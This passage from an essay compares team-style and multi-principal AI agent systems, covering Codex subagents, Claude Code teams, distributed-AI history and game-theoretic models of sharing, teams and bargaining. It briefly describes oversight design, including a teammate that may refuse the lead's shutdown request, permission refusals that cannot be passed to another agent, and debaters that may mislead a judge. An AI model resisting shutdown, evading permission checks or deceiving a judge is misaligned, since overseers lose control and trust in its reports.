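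The user sets the goal here, while the lead agent decides how many subagents to use and when the research is complete. Anthropic influences these decisions through its prompts, suggesting one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research. In the version Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent had to wait for each group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked. The subagents could not coordinate with each other either.

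Anthropic's early versions had failures much like CAMEL's. The lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, and agents sometimes searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others did the same work on 2025 supply chains. The duplication wasted computing time and benefited nobody. Anthropic again fixed these problems mainly with better prompts, including more detailed instructions from the lead agent to its subagents.

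By March 2026, coding tools widely supported subagents, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. One such tool is OpenAI's Codex. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of May 2026, Codex created subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. A user might ask for one agent to check code for security problems, another for bugs and another for ease of maintenance. Codex then waits for all the results and combines them in one response. OpenAI recommends keeping the main agent focused on requirements, decisions and final outputs, and having the subagents return summaries rather than everything they found.

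The user can tell Codex to redirect or stop a subagent. Subagents inherit the user's restrictions on what Codex may do on the computer. If a subagent needs further permission, the request goes to the user, and if the request can't reach the user, the action fails. By default, at most six agent threads can be open at once, and subagents can't create their own subagents. OpenAI advises against letting them do so without a specific need, because a broad instruction could then cause repeated delegation.

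OpenAI has since tried a looser arrangement for developers who build products on its models. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test feature that a developer switches on with one setting. The main model can then create a tree of subagents on OpenAI's servers, send them messages and give them further tasks. All of them use the model and tools that the developer specified in the original request. Unlike in MetaGPT, the developer doesn't have to define a role for each agent, but all the agents still work to answer one request.

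La Malfa and colleagues' criticism of scripted cooperation applies well to CAMEL, and less well to a system whose lead agent invents the roles during the run. Such a lead agent has much more freedom than CAMEL's task specifier, but it still serves only one principal.

### Who can stop a team?

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an experimental feature in which the agents also talk to each other directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the user describes a task and, if they like, the teammates they want. The main Claude session leads the team, creating the teammates and a list of tasks they can claim. Each teammate has its own working memory and does not see the lead's earlier conversation with the user, so the lead's instructions have to include whatever the teammate needs.

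Some of the software's rules keep the agents from interfering with each other's work. If two teammates try to claim the same task at once, a file lock lets only one succeed. A task that depends on another can't be claimed until the other is complete. Anthropic also advises users to give each teammate its own set of files, because two teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work.

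Users can also set teammates against each other. Anthropic's example is an app that closes after one message when it should stay connected. The user asks for five teammates, each with its own theory of the fault, and tells them to try to disprove each other's theories. A single agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking, and Anthropic expects a theory that the other teammates fail to disprove to be more likely to be right.

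The user has more power over the team than the lead does. A teammate may refuse the lead's request to shut down and explain why, but the user can stop any teammate by selecting it and pressing one key. The user can also give any teammate new instructions without going through the lead. No teammate can replace the lead or create its own team. Once the feature is on, however, Claude can start teammates during ordinary work without asking the user for confirmation.

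Permission questions also go to the user. A teammate cannot consent on the user's behalf, and a teammate that has been refused permission for an action cannot get around the refusal by passing the action to another. Claude Code labels messages between agents as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. In one of its modes, it treats another agent's claim that the user has approved something as untrusted. These precautions are reasonable even in a team, because a cooperative teammate may still be wrong about what the user said.

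A teammate can prepare a plan before it changes anything and ask the lead to approve it, but the software approves the plan automatically and the lead never reviews it. Supervision comes instead from the later requests for permission, provided that the user has not switched them off.

### AutoGen's successor

In October 2025, Microsoft introduced a replacement for AutoGen, the Microsoft Agent Framework, which combined AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for connecting AI to business software. Microsoft said developers wanted AutoGen's new ideas together with Semantic Kernel's stability. VentureBeat reported at the time that Microsoft had promised to keep providing bug fixes and security updates for AutoGen but would not invest in new features. The notes that accompany AutoGen's code now describe the project as "community managed" and direct new users to its successor.

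The Agent Framework reached version 1.0 in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), it keeps AutoGen's group chat and several other patterns, including ones where agents work in sequence, work in parallel or hand a job to one another. In Microsoft's simplest example of a team, a copywriter agent drafts an advertising line and a reviewer agent comments on it. The developer writes both agents' instructions, fixes their order and supplies the task. With any of the patterns, a developer can require a person's approval at chosen points, and can pause a long run and resume it later. One developer can thus set the agents' goal and keep the ability to stop them, much as in AutoGen.

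The new framework also lets agents exchange messages with agents built in other frameworks, through a shared protocol called A2A. If both agents belong to the same company, they can still be a team. But the other agent may belong to a supplier or a customer. In that case, a developer who pauses a run stops only the agents on their own side, and the other company decides what its agent does next.

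## How did one name come to cover both?

Researchers were studying agents with different owners long before language models could run agents. In the 1980s they called their field distributed AI, and most of their work dealt with teams. By 1994 two researchers in the field were complaining that "multi-agent" had come to mean almost anything.

### The benevolent agent

Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, objected that virtually everyone in distributed AI gave their agents identical goals, or at least goals that didn't conflict. Such agents share their data freely and carry out any task that another agent requests. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption. It simplified the research but ruled out every situation in which an agent has a reason to refuse a request.

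They didn't think the alternative was total conflict. One of their examples is an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with someone else's secretary while representing its owner's wishes. Another is two driverless military vehicles from opposing armes that meet and might both gain by avoiding a fight for now. Both are mixed-motive games, in the terms Dafoe and colleagues used in 2020.

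Rosenschein and Genesereth also proposed a way for such agents to make deals. Each agent lists all the outcomes it is willing to accept. If some outcomes appear on every list, a fair arbiter picks one and the agents must carry it out. If none do, each agent makes the move it had chosen in case there was no deal. Suppose the seller of the folding bicycle would accept $60 or more and the buyer would pay up to $70. Both lists would include every price from $60 to $70, and the arbiter might choose $65. Rosenschein and Genesereth proved that, if the others' offers are rational and fixed in advance, an agent never needs to list an outcome that is worse for everybody than some alternative. The scheme requires an arbiter that both sides accept and some way to enforce the deal, but the developer of a team usually needs neither.

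The word "multi-agent" still covered both kinds of system. Rosenschein and Genesereth used it for the whole subject, including benevolent agents, and their model also covers agents with identical goals. They suggested that the model could be useful within a team. For example, robots building a space station all want it finished, but one may run low on fuel while another needs its help, and they could settle such minor conflicts by negotiating.

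### Two branches of distributed AI

In *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), Durfee and Rosenschein wrote that "multiagent systems" was at first the name of only the newer of two branches of distributed AI. Researchers in the older branch, distributed problem solving, started with a problem and built several agents to solve it. Because they had programmed the agents themselves, they could rely on them to follow instructions. The newer branch borrowed from economics and game theory and assumed only that each agent would try to do well for itself. Its researchers asked under what conditions such agents would still tell the truth, share work and keep agreements.

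By 1994 people were applying the term "multi-agent system" to any system of interacting agents. Durfee and Rosenschein remarked that multi-agent systems had begun as a part of distributed AI, but there would now be a conference on multi-agent systems with distributed AI as one of its topics. They suspected that many newcomers only vaguely knew what the two terms had once meant.

Their main example of problem solving is the Contract Net, a method for sharing out work. An agent with a task announces it to the others. Those that could do it reply with an honest estimate of how well they would do it, and the agent with the best estimate gets the job. The agents help without payment or any other incentive. The method can still allocate tasks badly, for instance when the only agent suited to an important task is busy with one that any of the others could have done.

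Durfee and Rosenschein considered three tests for separating the two branches. One was whether the agents are benevolent. Another was whether they have common goals, but this depends on how broadly one describes a goal. For example, agents in PERSUADER, a program from the 1980s, represented the opposing sides in a labour dispute. Both sides wanted a contract, but they had very different preferences about its terms. The same problem arises with the bicycle, since the buyer and the seller both wanted a sale.

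The last test was whether a single designer had built all the agents. Durfee and Rosenschein found this unclear too, because a designer can specify a great deal or very little. If a designer only sets some laws that every agent must obey, the agents can still have different plans and goals. Anthropic's week-long market is a modern example of the difficulty. Its agents would count as a team by this test, because one company set them all up, but not by a test that counted principals, because they bought and sold for 69 different people.

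CAMEL, by contrast, passes all three tests for distributed problem solving. Its agents help each other by default, they share a task, and the same researchers wrote both prompts. AutoGen's coding teams also pass. Most of the best-known "multi-agent" frameworks of 2023 would therefore count as distributed problem solving, not multi-agent systems, in the vocabulary that Durfee and Rosenschein wanted to revive.

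Durfee and Rosenschein also warned that nobody can classify a system just by watching it. Agents with a common goal may distract each other or work at cross purposes, which can look like rivalry. They therefore suggested that the two terms might be better as names for research questions than for systems. They compared two projects on how agents with separate plans can agree on a joint plan. In one, the researchers asked how quickly the agents could coordinate and what happened when messages got lost. In the other, Ephrati and Rosenschein ignored lost messages and asked what would happen if some of the agents were insincere. The methods had a lot in common, but a developer who read only about the first project would not have learned about insincere agents.

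Durfee and Rosenschein left it to other researchers to decide which way of making the distinction was right, but they thought the choice had practical value. A team that controls all the software for managing a computer network can use methods from distributed problem solving, whereas an open system, which outsiders' agents can join, needs methods that account for agents with their own preferences.

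### One seller, two kinds of partner

Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, drew almost the same line as the later distinction between principals. Kraus imagined several companies whose agents buy and sell clothes and furniture on the web. When a seller agent deals with another company's buyer agent, each acts in its own company's interest, though both may gain by cooperating. The same seller agent may also work with another agent from its own company, and then the two share the goal of benefiting that company.

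Kraus thought the two cases called for different techniques. For agents with their own interests, she recommended game theory. In one of her projects, several information servers had to agree on where to store new sets of data, and each server had its own preferences. The servers took turns proposing an arrangement. The others could accept it, reject it and wait for the next proposal, or abandon the negotiation. Because delay made every server worse off, Kraus and her colleagues showed that the servers had stable strategies that led to an efficient agreement without delay.

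Kraus describes these servers as having "no common interest". But she assumes that some agreements are better for all of them than abandoning the talks, so in the terms of the 2020 agenda their motives are mixed. She also allows for other cases between the extremes, such as taxi drivers who each want to earn more but work together to take on bigger jobs.

In a footnote to her 1997 article, Kraus repeated the old division, which placed cooperative agents under distributed problem solving and self-motivated agents under multi-agent systems. But in the title she used "multi-agent" for both kinds, so the article contained both the narrow and the broad sense of the term.

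She also pointed out that game theorists usually assume players know what they want, but somebody who builds an automated negotiator has to write its preferences down, usually as a function that scores each outcome. For the servers, this function had to include the costs of storage and retrieval and the distances between servers. Anyone who read the function could see whose interests an agent served. Developers of language-model agents more often write a role in plain English and leave the payoff unstated, which may be one reason people now confuse roles with interests.

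### What did CAMEL mean by Cooperative AI?

In their discussion of earlier research, Li and colleagues define Cooperative AI as AI systems designed to work with people and other AI systems "to achieve common goals". For this definition they cite Claus and Boutilier's 1998 paper on learning in "cooperative multiagent systems" and Wooldridge's 2009 textbook on multi-agent systems. Both are older than the research programme that Dafoe and colleagues proposed under the same name in 2020. Li and colleagues cite the 2020 agenda two sentences later, but only for the technical, ethical and social challenges of building such systems.

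Li and colleagues seem to have combined the older adjective "cooperative" with the newer name "Cooperative AI". The adjective had long described systems whose agents work together. Dafoe and colleagues used "Cooperative AI" for a kind of problem, in which agents could all do better but may fail to. A team fits both descriptions. Two companies that can't agree on a contract have a problem that belongs in the 2020 agenda, but it would be odd to call their agents systems designed to achieve common goals.

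The difference is not entirely sharp. PERSUADER's two sides shared a goal if reaching a contract counts as one. Li and colleagues also say that cooperative systems take account of other agents' needs, which a considerate negotiator could also do.

They sort earlier work by whether AI agents communicate in a competitive or a cooperative setting. Their examples of competition are programs that play backgammon and Go, which are games of pure conflict. Under cooperation they cite the 2020 agenda alongside research on Hanabi, a game in which all players share one score. They have no category for mixed motives, so they leave out most of what the agenda was meant to cover.

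Li and colleagues make clear, however, that their own experiments are about agents with common interests. They offer their software to several fields, including Cooperative AI and game-theory simulations. A researcher could give CAMEL's agents opposing goals and private instructions, but would have to rewrite the agents' prompts.

Their introduction is looser. To explain why their work matters, they say that the dynamics of "collaborating or competing agents" are key to the success of AI systems. They cite Dafoe and colleagues again here, but also Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, so it would be unwise to read much into the citations. The experiments that follow are about collaboration. Li and colleagues never claim that the experiments are evidence about competition, though a careless reader might take them that way.

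### Where do surveys put debate?

Surveys of language-model agents often classify multi-agent systems as cooperative, competitive or mixed. Doing this properly requires a rule for deciding which agents are in conflict. Debate between agents is a useful test of the rule, because the agents argue against each other but may serve one developer who only wants the right answer.

Hao and colleagues have a rule based on payoffs. For mixed-motive systems they write the payoff to agent i, when all the agents together take the actions a, as

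uᵢ(a) = αᵢvᵢ(a) + (1 − αᵢ)v(a)

Here vᵢ is the agent's private payoff, v is a payoff shared by the whole group, and αᵢ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how selfish the agent is.

Suppose two debaters defend different answers, exactly one of which is right, and a judge adopts the winner's answer. Each debater's private payoff is 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and their shared payoff is 1 if the judge adopts the right answer and 0 otherwise. If the private payoff has weight α and the shared payoff has weight 1 − α, the debater with the wrong answer gets α if it wins and 1 − α if it loses. It therefore does better by losing when α is below one half, and by misleading the judge when α is above one half. The debaters might have the same roles and make the same opening speeches in either case.

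Hao and colleagues nevertheless put debate under competitive systems, next to tests in which language models play board and card games against each other, where one player's win really is the other's loss. They seem to have sorted debate by the agents' roles, but their other choices mostly fit their definitions. They put CAMEL, MetaGPT and AutoGen under cooperative systems, and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, under mixed motives.

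Their definition of cooperation also has a gap. They say that agents in a cooperative system pursue a shared objective, often written as a welfare function, which combines the agents' individual payoffs into one number. But one can write a welfare function for almost any group, including the bicycle's buyer and seller, whose gains add up to a total that neither agent was trying to maximise.

In another survey, *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, He, Treude and Lo (2024) treat debate as cooperation instead. They describe agents that work towards a common goal through "collaborative activities like debate and discussion". They value debate because agents that examine each other's answers may catch mistakes, much as programmers do when they review each other's code. Cooperation is the better description of most debates between one developer's agents.

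He and colleagues also allow for competition, in which agents pursue individual goals that may conflict. But they treat competition as a feature of the orchestration software, and they include such software in their definition of a language-model multi-agent system. The definition suits teams and can also cover a market that one company runs for everyone, such as the one Anthropic ran. It fits badly when two companies' agents exchange messages and neither company manages the other's agent.

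Several of the systems in the survey have agents whose roles suggest different interests. In one, agents playing a product owner, a developer, a quality tester and a manager decide which features users need most. In a real company, people in these roles might well disagree for selfish reasons, since the developer has to do the extra work and the manager has to pay for it. The agents have no free time or budget of their own to protect. In another system, Elicitron, agents play the users of a product and describe their difficulties with it. They may help a designer notice what real users need, but they don't act on behalf of any real user.

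### What La Malfa and colleagues object to

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, La Malfa and colleagues broadly criticize how researchers apply the term "multi-agent" to language models. None of their four complaints is that the agents have the same principal.

La Malfa and colleagues think that most language-model agents lack social behaviour. Companies train the models to answer users, not to deal with other agents. They say an agent should be able to work out what others want, negotiate with them and enlist their help. They cite a study that traced 37% of failures in language-model systems to poor coordination or misalignment between agents, and suggest that models should learn to cooperate and compete from the start of training.

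La Malfa and colleagues also object to environments built around language models. Earlier researchers tried to design a shared environment that any kind of agent could enter. Most of the roughly 110 recent papers that La Malfa and colleagues sorted by environment describe it in text instead. They argue that text is ambiguous and takes a lot of space to store, and that language models lose track of what has happened. Many of the environments are also meant to be deterministic, so the same actions should always have the same results, but a language model may act differently each time it faces the same situation.

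La Malfa and colleagues also think that agents should be able to act asynchronously, meaning without waiting for their turn, as people do when they exchange emails. They would like agents to use structured languages for routine messages, because a sentence like "a car is coming" could be a remark or a warning. Finally, they complain that researchers announce "emergent" behaviour without defining or measuring it. Behaviour is emergent if a group shows it but its members alone do not. Of more than 60 papers that mention such behaviour, they found only a few with clear measures.

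For their best-known count, La Malfa and colleagues searched the literature from 2022 to 2025 and found 22 works that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous interaction. For comparison, they mention a list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents. They give that list only as a reference and do not say that they checked every paper on it, so we can't conclude that 22 in 1,400 papers deal with the subject. They also seem to have counted generously, since the 22 include CAMEL, whose two agents strictly take turns.

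The list of 22 also shows that agents' timing has little to do with their interests. It includes CAMEL, AutoGen and other team frameworks, but also Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, and a study of Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. A company's warehouse robots could meet every requirement in the position paper (independent timing, a precise common language and long training in how to work together) while all serving that company. The two agents that haggled over the bicycle would fail several of these requirements, since they were copies of a language model bargaining in ordinary language, but they had different principals.

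La Malfa and colleagues come closest to discussing agents' interests when they write about specialisation. They observe that developers often specialise several models to maximise a single objective, such as accuracy, and that some of these systems amount to little more than a majority vote. Although such a system has only one goal, their objection is that its members hardly interact. They would presumably accept a team with a single goal if its members did interact.

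They also set out replies that a critic might make. Central orchestration may be enough for complex work, without special social training. Most practical jobs may not need an open environment, and better memory may fix the models' forgetfulness. Natural language may be good enough if developers cut unnecessary messages. La Malfa and colleagues answer this last point by noting that one method reduced the amount of text by 28–73% but required expensive training that had to be repeated for each new task. A critic could reply to the complaint about emergence that biologists learned a great deal about flocks of birds by watching them before anyone had a precise measure.

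The reply about orchestration is strong when the aim is to finish a job for one user, because a user who gets a working program has little reason to care whether the agents that wrote it negotiated. It is much weaker when agents have different principals, because those principals may not accept the same orchestrator. La Malfa and colleagues could have made this argument but didn't.

Some of the criticism by La Malfa and colleagues is also out of date. Their counts stop in spring 2025, and in the Claude Code teams of 2026, teammates work at the same time and message each other directly. This is much closer to the independent timing the researchers asked for, though all the teammates still work for one user.

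### A shared word or a confusion?

There is a good case for using "multi-agent" broadly, because the word has nearly always covered both kinds of system. Rosenschein and Genesereth used it that way in 1985, and Kraus did in 1997. Hao and colleagues cite a textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown that describes multi-agent systems as autonomous entities whose interests or information may differ. A team fits this description if its members know different things, as AutoGen's Writer and Safeguard do. By 1994, the word was no longer exclusive to people who studied rivals, long before researchers built the frameworks of 2023.

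Many authors also say which kind of multi-agent system they mean. Li and colleagues do so in the first sentence about their method. The paper by He and colleagues is about software engineering, where agents normally share a goal, so few readers would look there for advice on bargaining.

Some of the confusion goes beyond the shared word. Li and colleagues define a field more narrowly than its founders did, and Hao and colleagues define competition by payoffs but then classify debate by its appearance. These mistakes can mislead anyone who uses the categories to look for evidence. For example, a company that wants to know how its agent will behave towards a competitor's agent might search under "competitive systems" and find studies of debaters that had nothing to gain from deceiving each other. But neither Li and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues make the more serious mistake of claiming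 that a result from a team must also hold between rivals.

No one knows how often researchers make that further mistake. La Malfa and colleagues counted papers by environment, timing and claims of emergence, and He and colleagues sorted 71 studies by the stage of software development they addressed. Neither counted papers by whether the agents' interests agreed. Dafoe and colleagues' citation analysis looked at interests, but it relied on keywords and predates the rise of language-model teams. Anyone who repeated it today with "debate" as a keyword for conflict would probably count many teams as rivals.

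## What changes formally when agents answer to different principals?

Two agents research the same market, and each can either share what it finds or withhold it. They choose at the same time. Sharing helps the agent that receives the information and costs the agent that gives it away:

| | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only agent 1 shares | 0 | 4 | 4 |
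| Only agent 2 shares | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither shares | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the agents belong to two companies, and each agent counts only its own company's payoff. If the other agent shares, an agent gets 4 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If the other agent withholds, it gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. Withholding is better by 1 either way, so both agents withhold and each company gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had shared. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome in which both withhold is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone.

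If one company owns both agents and counts the sum of their payoffs, sharing is always better. When an agent switches from withholding to sharing, the sum rises from 4 to 6 if the other agent shares, and from 2 to 4 if it doesn't. The agents, information and task are the same as before, and only the payoffs that each agent's principal counts have changed.

### How much must an agent care about the other side?

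To cover intermediate cases, suppose each agent values its own payoff plus λ times the other agent's. Agents of two companies that are indifferent to each other have λ = 0, and agents with the same owner have λ = 1. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that switches to sharing loses 1 and gives the other 3. The switching agent values this change at 3λ − 1, which is positive when λ is above 1/3.

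Writing out both cases gives the same threshold. If the other agent shares, sharing is at least as good as withholding when 3 + 3λ ≥ 4. If the other agent withholds, the condition is 4λ ≥ 1 + λ. Both reduce to λ ≥ 1/3. The threshold is what an agent loses by sharing divided by what the other agent gains, so it depends on the payoffs. If an agent lost 2 by sharing and the other still gained 3, λ would have to be at least 2/3.

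Hao and colleagues give an agent's private payoff a weight α, which measures much the same thing as λ but rises as the agent becomes more selfish. If the group's shared payoff is the sum of the private payoffs, then λ = 1 − α, and the agents share when α is below 2/3. If the shared payoff is the average, they share only when α is below 1/2. An agent with α = 1/2 therefore prefers to share when payoffs are summed but is indifferent when they are averaged, so a value of α means little unless the scale is also given.

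Sharing can be each agent's best choice even when their interests aren't identical. At λ = 1/2, an agent values being the only one to withhold at 4 and being the only one to share at 2. The two agents would therefore disagree about which of them should share if only one did, but each does best by sharing, regardless of what the other does.

A developer who owns both agents can tell them to maximize the sum of their payoffs. A company dealing with another company may not want an agent with a high λ. Suppose its agent learned to maximize the sum while working in a team, and now meets an agent with λ = 0. The company's agent shares and the other withholds, so the company gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got if its agent had also withheld. The sum is 4 instead of 2, but the other company gets all of it. Whether language models carry such habits from teams to rivals is a question for experiments.

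### What makes rivals share?

Two companies that don't care about each other can still get their agents to share if something lowers the payoff from withholding, such as a penalty. Suppose a court or trading platform takes an amount f from any company whose agent withholds. Withholding then brings 4 − f if the other agent shares and 1 − f if it doesn't, compared with 3 and 0 for sharing. The two choices are equal when f is 1, and sharing is better when f is higher. If the enforcer catches only half the offenders, that threshold rises to 2.

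*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a similar case with traffic. Drivers choose between a road that always takes one unit of time, say an hour, and one that takes x hours when a fraction x of all drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers used each road, the average would be 45 minutes. A toll on the second road equivalent to x hours makes it feel twice as slow, and drivers split equally. A company that owned all the cars could get the same result without a toll by sending half of them each way.

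The other option is repetition. Suppose the two agents meet again and again, and value each round at γ times the round before it. This number, the discount factor, can also stand for the chance that another round will take place. Each agent shares until the other withholds, and from then on it withholds for ever. If both keep sharing, each gets

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

An agent that withholds now gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round:

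4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that sharing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + γ, or γ ≥ 1/3. More generally, Garrido-Merchán gives the threshold as the gain from one betrayal divided by the difference between the betrayer's payoff and the payoff under punishment, which here is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1). In his own example, a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, which raises the threshold to 1/2.

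Permanent retaliation is harsh, and agents might prefer a rule such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move. In the sharing game, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation when the discount factor is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation. With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, the discount factor must be at least 2/3. Below that, an agent can profit by alternating between defection and cooperation, because each defection brings only one round of punishment.

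The repetition has to be indefinite. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by withholding in it. They then have no reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even without a known end, repetition makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it. Withholding in every round is also an equilibrium, and the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than 1. Garrido-Merchán therefore warns readers of experiments on repeated dilemmas that the rate of cooperation depends on the discount factor and on how much the agents can remember, so two experiments that differ in these may disagree even if the agents learn in the same way.

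Retaliation also requires an agent to notice that the other has withheld something. This is difficult with information, because an agent that sends nothing may have found nothing. When agents have only unreliable evidence of what the others did, they must either sometimes punish an innocent partner or let some offenders go unpunished.

In a team (λ = 1), each agent does best by sharing, even if the two agents meet only once, remember nothing and face no punishment. The team's owner may still want to know when an agent fails to pass something on, but in order to fix the fault rather than to penalize the agent.

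### Why teams remain hard

Economists call a decision problem a team decision problem when several decision-makers share one payoff. The term comes from Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who studied how members of an organisation should act when they want the same result but each knows something different. Members of such a team have no reason to mislead each other, but each still has to act without knowing everything the others know.

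Garrido-Merchán gives a small example. Someone is trapped behind one of two doors, each equally likely. Two rescuers each get a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and each must then choose a door without talking to the other. They score 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If they split up, they receive a penalty.

Suppose the penalty for splitting up is 2. If both rescuers follow their signals, they both choose correctly 64% of the time, both choose wrongly 4% of the time and split up 32% of the time, for an average score of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals brings the average down to −0.4, and the rescuers do better by agreeing beforehand always to enter, say, the left door, which scores 0 on average. Their signals are as accurate as before, but acting on them is too risky once the penalty exceeds 18.75.

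A planner who saw both signals would average 6. The rescuers could also average 6 if one could send the other a single word, because both could then enter the door the sender's signal pointed to. The receiver would have no reason to doubt the message. The same word would be much less useful to two rival treasure hunters, since the sender might prefer the other to enter the wrong door.

Most teams have to make a series of decisions, and what they do now affects what they face later. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by the following parts:

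- a set of possible states of the world and a starting state;
- a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions;
- the probability of what each agent then observes;
- one reward, which depends on the state and on all the actions;
- a number of steps.

An agent's policy specifies its action after every possible sequence of its own observations. The team's problem is to find the policies, one for each agent, that together maximize expected total reward.

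The agents in this model are a team because they share a single reward. If each agent has its own reward and everything else stays the same, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. In general, there is then no best set of policies, because a set that is best for one agent may be bad for another, so researchers look for equilibria.

Bernstein and colleagues wanted to know how hard the team's problem is for a computer. They compared it with the problem of a single controller. When the controller sees the full state, a computer can find the best policy in an amount of time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, which computer scientists usually regard as manageable. When the controller sees only part of the state, a polynomial-time method probably doesn't exist. For two or more agents with separate observations, Bernstein and colleagues proved that it doesn't.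 The problem is complete for a class called nondeterministic exponential time, and they expect any exact method to need doubly exponential time in the worst case. (They assume that the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.)

Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares on an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square, without knowing which square the other saw. The team loses a point if the two tiles couldn't both be part of a correct tiling of the grid, for instance because the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. The agents can be sure not to lose a point only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid, and working out whether one exists is known to be extremely hard. The proof would not work if either agent could see both squares.

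A single agent with partial information can summarize everything it has seen as a set of probabilities over the states of the world. An agent with a teammate must also estimate what the teammate has seen, because this determines what the teammate will do, while the teammate is estimating what the first agent has seen. Garrido-Merchán counts 16,384 possible pairs of policies for two agents that each have two actions and two possible observations per step, over three steps. A fourth step raises the number to about a billion.

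These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and many teams face easier problems. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of team problem whose difficulty ranges down to polynomial time, including some in which the agents work towards set goals and don't affect each other's part of the world. They also found that letting the agents communicate can improve their performance but doesn't reduce the worst-case difficulty of any class they studied, probably because the agents then have to decide when a message is worth sending. Bernstein and colleagues mention two robots that are pushing a box together and lose pushing time whenever they stop to talk.

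Developers of language-model agents don't normally compute optimal policies, so these results don't directly limit what a team of these agents can do. They do explain why agents that share a goal can still work together badly. When Anthropic's subagents duplicated each other's research on computer chips, for example, each subagent, like the rescuers, had a reasonable plan but couldn't see what the others were doing.

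A team can also get stuck with a poor convention. Suppose two agents score 0 if both use an old file format, 10 if both use a new one and −5 if they use different ones. If both use the old format, either agent would lower the score by switching alone. Garrido-Merchán points out that every optimal plan for a team is an equilibrium, but many equilibria are far from optimal. Here the owner can fix the problem by telling both agents to switch.

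### When can one controller replace a team?

If all the agents see the same things, or can freely tell each other everything, a single controller can choose every action, and the team is just a convenient way to divide the labour.

A single controller can also stand in for a team whose members have private information. Garrido-Merchán describes the method, which comes from control theory. An imaginary coordinator knows only the information that all the agents share. Because each agent's action should depend on what it sees privately, the coordinator chooses a rule for each agent rather than an action. Each rescuer, for example, has four possible rules: always go left, always go right, follow the signal or do the opposite. The coordinator can compare all 16 pairs of rules before the rescue begins and hand out the best pair, which makes it do exactly as well as the best possible team.

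The coordinator lets us treat the team's problem as one decision-maker's problem, but the problem is still large. If each of three agents has eight possible private observations and four actions, the coordinator has about 280 trillion combinations of rules to choose from at a single step.

Two independent principals can't generally hand their agents over to such a coordinator, because the coordinator needs a single payoff to maximise. Someone who owns both agents in the sharing game is equally happy with payoffs of 3 and 3 or 6 and 0, since both total 6. But if separate companies owned the agents, the one receiving 0 would refuse, since it could get 1 by withholding. For two players with directly opposed interests, the theory still allows coordinators, but each side needs its own, and the two coordinators then play a game against each other.

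The companies could jointly appoint a coordinator and bind themselves to follow it. This would work well in the sharing game, since both prefer 3 to 1 and the payoffs are known. It is harder when the coordinator has to ask each company what an outcome is worth to it. A buyer and a seller, for example, have a reason to lie about what a trade is worth to them, whereas the rescuers would report their signals truthfully because a false report could only hurt them.

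### What private information costs

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that this reason to lie can prevent mutually beneficial deals even under the best possible bargaining procedure. They considered one seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but knows only a range of possible values for the other. An ideal procedure would lead to a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They asked whether any procedure could achieve this if honesty had to be in both parties' interests, neither could be made to take part at an expected loss, and no outsider paid a subsidy.

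No procedure can, provided that the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible. The result covers haggling, sealed offers, arbitrators and any other rules, because of the revelation principle. Suppose both sides use some method of bargaining in the way that serves them best. A trusted broker could replace that method by asking each side for its true value, working out how each would have bargained and imposing the outcome. If either side could gain by lying to the broker, it could have gained by bargaining differently in the first place. It is therefore enough to prove that no broker can succeed.

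Suppose the seller's and the buyer's values for an object are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A single owner of both sides would move the object whenever the buyer's side valued it more, for an expected gain of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best procedure for separate traders produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) gives the expected gain under that procedure as 9/64, or about 84% of what the single owner would get.

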